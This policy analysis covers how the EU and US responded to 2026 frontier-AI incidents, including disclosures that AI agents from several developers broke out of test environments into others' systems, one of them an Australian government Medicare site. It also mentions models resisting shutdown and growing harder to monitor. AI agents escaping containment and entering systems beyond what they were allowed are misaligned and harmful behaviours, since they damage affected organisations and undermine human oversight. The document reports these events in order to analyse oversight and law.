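Loss of control is even harder to legislate against, because experts disagree about how likely it is and the worst harm hasn't happened. Officials can check whether a system produces nude images, but there is no agreed test for whether a model will resist being shut down a year from now. A ban on the most capable models would also take away tools that European companies use every day. Lawmakers could model a law on the Grok ban and outlaw AI agents that lack adequate safeguards, but they would first have to agree on which safeguards work.

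## The frontier-model incidents of 2026 and how Europe responded

Three events in 2026 tested whether a shock would speed up Europe's oversight of the most capable AI models. In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model with unusual hacking abilities, and did not let the EU's authorities test it. In June, the American government cut off foreign users' access to Anthropic's strongest models. From July on, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google disclosed that their models had entered other organisations' computer systems. European officials reacted to all three, but several steps that look like reactions were already scheduled.

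### Who could test Mythos

Anthropic gave a preview of Mythos to a small group of mainly American companies, including Amazon, Apple and JPMorganChase, so that they could fix weaknesses in their software before attackers found them. Britain's AI Security Institute could also test the model, but the European Commission could not. By 11 May the Commission had been asking for access for weeks and had held four or five meetings with the company, according to *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* (Schaefer, 2026). European banks were particularly worried because many of them run old software and their largest American competitors already had access.

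Harry Law, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, suggested that Anthropic wanted only the best outside testers, to limit leaks and bureaucracy. He called the AI Office "an unknown quantity" and said the British institute had a proven record. His explanation fits the view that Europe's main problem is a lack of capacity. But the White House also opposed wider access to Mythos, and better engineers in Brussels would not have removed that objection. OpenAI offered the AI Office its own cybersecurity model that same month, so the office's limited record did not deter every developer.

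The AI Office's enforcement powers began only in August, so it could not force Anthropic to provide the model. Even with those powers, it might have struggled to demand a model that Anthropic had not put on sale in Europe.

In the meantime the Commission relied on existing laws. Despina Spanou, a senior Commission official, pointed to NIS2, a directive on the cybersecurity of essential services. According to IAPP, 21 of the 27 member states had written it into national law. By mid-July the Commission had also launched an Action Plan on Cybersecurity and AI. Lucilla Sioli, the head of the AI Office, said the plan contained a blueprint for organising access to such models, as White reported in *MEPs question Anthropic's EU standing, discuss digital sovereignty*. The plan came fairly quickly for a problem that arose in April, but an action plan doesn't oblige developers to share anything.

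### The day American models disappeared

On Friday 12 June, the American government ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals from its Mythos and Fable models. Britain lost access along with everyone else. British MP Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly been stripped of Fable 5 (Nolan, 2026, *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble*). The US Commerce Department had lifted the restriction by mid-July, after Anthropic worked to address the government's concerns.

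European politicians mostly concluded that Europe needed its own AI. Bruno Retailleau, a candidate in France's 2027 presidential election, called the cut-off a "wake-up call". The former prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and the internet, and warned that others can cut off infrastructure they control. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted the EU to pool computing power with countries such as Canada, Australia and Britain. None of the politicians Nolan quotes asked for stricter supervision of AI companies. Tom Tugendhat, a former British security minister, criticised his own country for putting safety ahead of building competitive AI.

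The Commission presented the European Technological Sovereignty Package, a set of proposals on chips, cloud computing and AI, on 3 June, nine days before the cut-off. It had announced one of the package's two main laws, the Cloud and AI Development Act, in April 2025. The cut-off therefore did not prompt the package, though it may have given governments a reason to take it more seriously.

The package had weaknesses. It set a target of €422 billion of investment over ten years without settling who would pay. Only about 10% of public cloud contracts would have to meet a strong standard of European control, and any supplier could compete for the rest. Cristina Caffarra, an economist who leads an industry campaign for European technology, called the package "very feeble" and said the Commission had weakened it under pressure from Washington.

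Europeans lost access to a leading model overnight in June, and officials who remember the complaints may hesitate to order one off the market themselves. But a company that has arranged a backup in case the US government cuts it off again will also cope better if the EU withdraws a model.

### Models inside other people's systems

The third shock was a series of disclosures, most of them about models that companies were testing.

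| Developer | Whose systems its models entered | When the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models | July |
| Anthropic | Three organisations | 30 July |
| OpenAI | A dormant German wiki | By early September |
| Google | Three companies | 18 September |
| OpenAI | RubyGems, a library of software packages (in May) | By 21 September |
| OpenAI | An Australian government website with Medicare data (in June) | Week of 21 September |

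Nobody noticed the Australian break-in for three months. It appears to be the first time a rogue agent broke into a government's computers, according to *‘Our industry sees the risks and is concerned’* (Forsdick, 2026).

OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about the Hugging Face and Anthropic incidents before making them public, according to Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents without undue delay, and in these cases the duty seems to have worked. But the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI did not submit a required report on RubyGems, according to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026). OpenAI did file a report on the German wiki incident, but the Commission would not say when it arrived, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident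 report on the hijacked German wiki*. Without that date, outsiders can't tell whether the company reported in time.

The Australian breach points to a bigger weakness. A company can't report an incident it hasn't noticed, and the AI Office has no independent way to find out what happens inside a laboratory in California unless an employee tells it.

### From cooperation to formal questions

The AI Office's powers to inspect and fine developers of general-purpose models took effect on 2 August, three days after Anthropic's disclosure. Lawmakers had set that date in 2024, so the incidents can't have caused it. If the incidents had happened six months earlier, the Office could have asked questions but not punished anyone.

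The first requests for information, on 24 August, also look more planned than reactive. According to *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026), they went to more than 30 companies and covered copyright as well as safety. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, writes that makers of models with systemic risk received additional questions. Constantin reports that Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, later said one topic was whether models run in environments they can't break out of. That would have been a sensible question in any year, though the summer's disclosures made it an obvious one.

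The incidents clearly did cause the next round of EU action. The AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests after judging the documents they had handed over voluntarily to be insufficient. dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported the requests on 9 October, ten weeks after Anthropic's disclosure. By late November, the Commission had also asked how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their security and risk assessments. According to Uuk, it also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

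Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or slip to January. Two days later, the Commission was still saying publicly that it was "currently assessing" the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

During the Grok scandal, the Commission took 28 days to open a formal case against X. It had not opened one over the rogue agents 129 days after Anthropic's disclosure. One possible reason is timidity. Another is that millions of people could see what Grok produced on a platform the Commission already supervised, while the companies hold most of the evidence about the rogue agents. The Commission also had more than two years of practice using its powers over platforms when it opened the case against X, but by early December it had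 held its powers over AI models for only about four months.

Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the AI Act, told Soares that the Office has the legal powers it needs but lacks the political backing, money and expertise to use them immediately. So far the Office has only made requests, but the civil society groups that wrote to EU leaders in November want it to escalate if necessary to evaluations, fines and removal from the market.

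### Whether the AI Act covers a model still in testing

A formal case would have to address whether the AI Act applies, because the Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a company puts a model on the market. The incidents at Hugging Face and at Anthropic's three victims all happened during testing, and several lawyers think that puts them outside the AI Office's authority.

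Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, described the Act to Soares as "product legislation", built around the moment when a company places something on the market. A model that escapes from a test enters the real world without being placed on the market, and Gori sees no clear consensus on how the Office's powers apply to it.

The Commission answers that developers of the most advanced models must assess and reduce systemic risks, including loss of control, "across the entire lifecycle of the model". In its view, the lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run, the first and longest stage of training, and ends when the company retires the model. The Act offers some support for this reading. For example, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold for systemic risk, and it can learn this well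 before the model goes on sale.

Suppose a developer starts training a model in January, the model breaks into a hospital's servers during a test in April, and the developer releases it in Europe in September. On the Commission's reading, the Office can then examine whether the April precautions were good enough. If the developer instead abandons the model in May and sells Europeans a different one, trained from scratch, the case for applying the Act is much weaker, because the model that caused the harm never reached the European market.

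A third possibility, between these two, is that the developer keeps working on the escaped model and sells the improved version. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines treat all versions from the same pre-training run as one model, so the Office could still examine what happened in April, although the guidelines don't bind the courts.

The exemption doesn't cover testing "in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, in order to gather data. An agent inside another company's servers is in the real world, but a company that meant to keep its model in a closed environment could argue that it never carried out such a trial.

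According to Stanciuc, people familiar with the planned investigations think the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. This may be the Commission's best argument, because it concerns how a company manages its risks and doesn't require the escape itself to be the offence. The argument is strongest against companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell related models in Europe, and weakest against a developer that keeps its most capable model for its own use.

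Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, says the power to take a model off the market achieves little when a company can tell the Office that it has fixed the fault, or that it has shut the model down and now uses another one. He suggests checking whether companies keep the promises they made under the code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed. Signatories have to reassess risks after a serious incident and add safeguards when a risk is no longer acceptable. Regulators could also spell out what they expect, for instance that a model has no internet access until its developer has solved the problem.

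Other laws fill only part of the gap. The EU's new product liability rules will let people claim compensation for harm from defective software, but only for products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Only individuals can claim, not companies such as Hugging Face. A manufacturer may also argue that a product left its control against its will. Gori asks whether it should be enough for an AI developer to say that it didn't want this to happen, or whether regulators should look at what the developer did to prevent it.

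Only the Court of Justice can settle the main question. If the Commission fines a company and loses in court, it will have weakened its own powers, though lawmakers will know which sentence to change. If it avoids the case, companies will still not know what the law requires of them during testing. Lawmakers could clarify the exemption without waiting for a judgment, but the Commission would first have to propose the change, and in September it said that no new safeguards were necessary.

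### "Everything in place"

On 16 September, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen told the European Parliament in her annual speech that she would bring the leading AI laboratories together to discuss how to "pace" the technology. Around the same time, a Commission spokesperson said the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards. The two statements are compatible, but a voluntary discussion about pace would be less urgent if the law already gave the Commission all the control it needed. Euronews' *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU* (2026) reported a mixed reception in Parliament, and sceptics noted that most leading developers are outside Europe.

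Three meetings in Dublin followed that autumn. On 19 September, EU countries said they wanted to keep up in using AI, but with robust regulation, according to Jornal Económico's *UE não quer ficar para trás na IA, mas com regulamentação robusta* (2026). On 14 October, Virkkunen told an AI summit there that the AI Office had started enforcing the rules and that AI must remain under human direction. The heads of government met on 13 November for their first dedicated strategic discussion of AI.

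António Costa, who chaired this meeting, had set three themes: competitiveness, independence from foreign technology and international cooperation on governing AI (The Brussels Times' *EU leaders to meet in Dublin for AI summit next week* (2026)). The preparatory note emphasised Europe's reliance on foreign chips, cloud services and advanced models, according to EconoTimes' *EU Leaders Debate Funding to Build Europe’s AI Capacity in Dublin* (2026). The guests were to be Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral, and Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who has long warned about AI's dangers, according to Xinhua's *EU leaders meet in Dublin to discuss AI, Ukraine peace talks* (2026). Safety was therefore on the agenda, but it competed for attention with investment and the war in Ukraine. The headline of Euronews' *Ukraine envoy row hijacks EU leaders’ first AI summit* (2026) suggests that Ukraine got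 more attention than AI.

The leaders called for more investment. Costa also stressed supervision, but the EU won't return to AI governance until February 2027, more than six months after Anthropic's disclosure. Xinhua reported that the French president, Emmanuel Macron, wanted faster decisions about computing power, capital and customers for European AI companies. The meeting produced no new rule, as informal meetings of this kind don't adopt laws, but the leaders could have asked the Commission for a proposal or promised the AI Office more staff. The published accounts don't mention either step.

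The Commission also renewed its push for a global AI agreement after the Democrats won both chambers of the US Congress in November, according to Financial Times reporting summarised by Uuk. Virkkunen named the G7, the G20 and the United Nations as places to pursue it, and argued that incidents like the one at Hugging Face often cross borders and are likely to happen again. Von der Leyen admitted that an agreement would take time.

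The Grok scandal, by contrast, produced a ban within six months. One difference was lucky timing. The Digital Omnibus was still under negotiation when Grok's images appeared, but it entered into force on 27 July 2026, three days before Anthropic's disclosure, so closing the testing gap would have required a new bill. The victims of the frontier-model incidents were also mostly organisations, and few voters know what Hugging Face is. Finally, nobody had a short, agreed remedy to put into a law. Europe's response was roughly what research on crises would predict in such a case, with more questions and speeches than legislation.

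This is not necessarily a failure. If the Commission is right about the Act's reach, the EU already has the law it needs, and the useful response is to enforce it. The October requests were a step towards enforcement that the Commission could not have taken a year earlier.

### What Washington did about the same incidents

The American response involved more proposals and fewer duties than Europe's. Members of Congress began introducing bills in July. By early August, the White House was reportedly considering an independent regulator for AI models, and the head of Google DeepMind had called for a dedicated oversight body, according to Faegre Drinker's *AI Briefing* (2026). A voluntary framework for testing frontier models also appeared in August, though probably more because of Trump's June order, which had asked for details within 60 days, than because of the incidents.

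On 24 September, Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced the most demanding of these ideas, a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department. Mills reports that companies could face civil penalties of up to $250,000 per violation, per day. A single violation lasting a year could bring penalties of up to about $91 million. An executive order and an accord with the industry on voluntary safety principles followed on 29 September.

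The table counts from Anthropic's disclosure on 30 July and separates steps that bind companies from those that don't.

| Date | Days | Step | Does it bind AI companies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 August | 25 | EU: first requests for information | Yes, they risk fines if they don't answer |
| 16 September | 48 | EU: von der Leyen's speech | No |
| 24 September | 56 | US: Schatz and Warner's bill | No, unless Congress passes it |
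| 29 September | 61 | US: industry accord | No, it has no penalties |
| 9 October | 71 | EU: report of requests about the incidents | Yes, as in August |
| 14 October | 76 | US: consumer regulator's subpoenas | Yes, they have to respond |
| 13 November | 106 | EU: leaders' meeting in Dublin | No |

By this measure, the two sides moved at about the same speed. Each made its first demands about the incidents in the first half of October, and neither had passed a new law on frontier models by early December.

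The American government showed in June, however, that it can stop a model within a day if it sees a threat to national security. The EU has not shown a comparable ability, and under the Act it would normally have to hear the company first. But the June order only restricted who could use the model. It did not require better testing by the developer or anyone else, and Washington withdrew it within about a month.

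### Why Paris, Berlin and Mistral distrusted a slowdown

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay arguing for a pause so that safety research could catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the idea. Amodei also said that Anthropic would give outside evaluators access to its models and training whatever its rivals did. On 23 September, Amodei and Altman briefed the UN Security Council.

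Some Europeans were unimpressed by the calls to slow down. France's finance minister, Roland Lescure, saw "self-interest" in companies asking everyone else to slow down while they were ahead. Germany's digital ministry said that halting AI development was not a viable option for Europe. Mistral accused the American companies of using the fear to "consolidate their market position" and to win rules that would hurt smaller competitors. Forsdick also describes European technology leaders who supported a slowdown, but those named include the regional heads of Anthropic and Microsoft, both American companies.

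The French and German governments responded to the proposal as if falling behind were a greater danger than AI accidents, and they had taken much the same position in the 2023 dispute over foundation models. A government that feared accidents most would probably have welcomed the proposal, particularly in a summer when agents were breaking into other people's servers.

It is reasonable to be suspicious when leading AI developers call for a pause, since they benefit if everyone stops. But who benefits depends on the kind of pause. Suppose, for illustration, that Mistral is 18 months behind the leading laboratories. If every developer stops for a year, Mistral will still be 18 months behind afterwards. If the pause covers only models stronger than the best available today, Mistral can keep working through the year and end up six months behind. A pause limited to the frontier would therefore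 help European developers catch up, unless it came with expensive rules for everyone.

There are other explanations besides fear of economic decline. Lescure and the German ministry may have doubted that a pause would hold. Daniel Hulme, the chief AI officer of the British advertising group WPP, didn't think every company and country would agree to one. Even Anthropic's own regional head said slowing down would need enforcement across countries, which doesn't exist. And von der Leyen was willing to discuss pace with the laboratories, so Europe had no single position.

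Sandra Wachter, a professor of technology and regulation at Oxford, questions the idea that Europe must race or be left behind. She told Nolan in a June interview that it helps AI developers. If she is right, American companies benefit when Europeans feel they are losing, because a government desperate to catch up is less willing to supervise any developer.

A better test of European governments' motives would be to offer them a pause on frontier development only, with binding inspections of American and Chinese laboratories. Nobody has made such an offer. Governments that mainly fear falling behind should welcome it because their own companies would narrow the gap with their rivals, and governments that mainly fear accidents should welcome it too. A refusal would suggest that they doubted the inspections or had come to depend on American models improving every few months.
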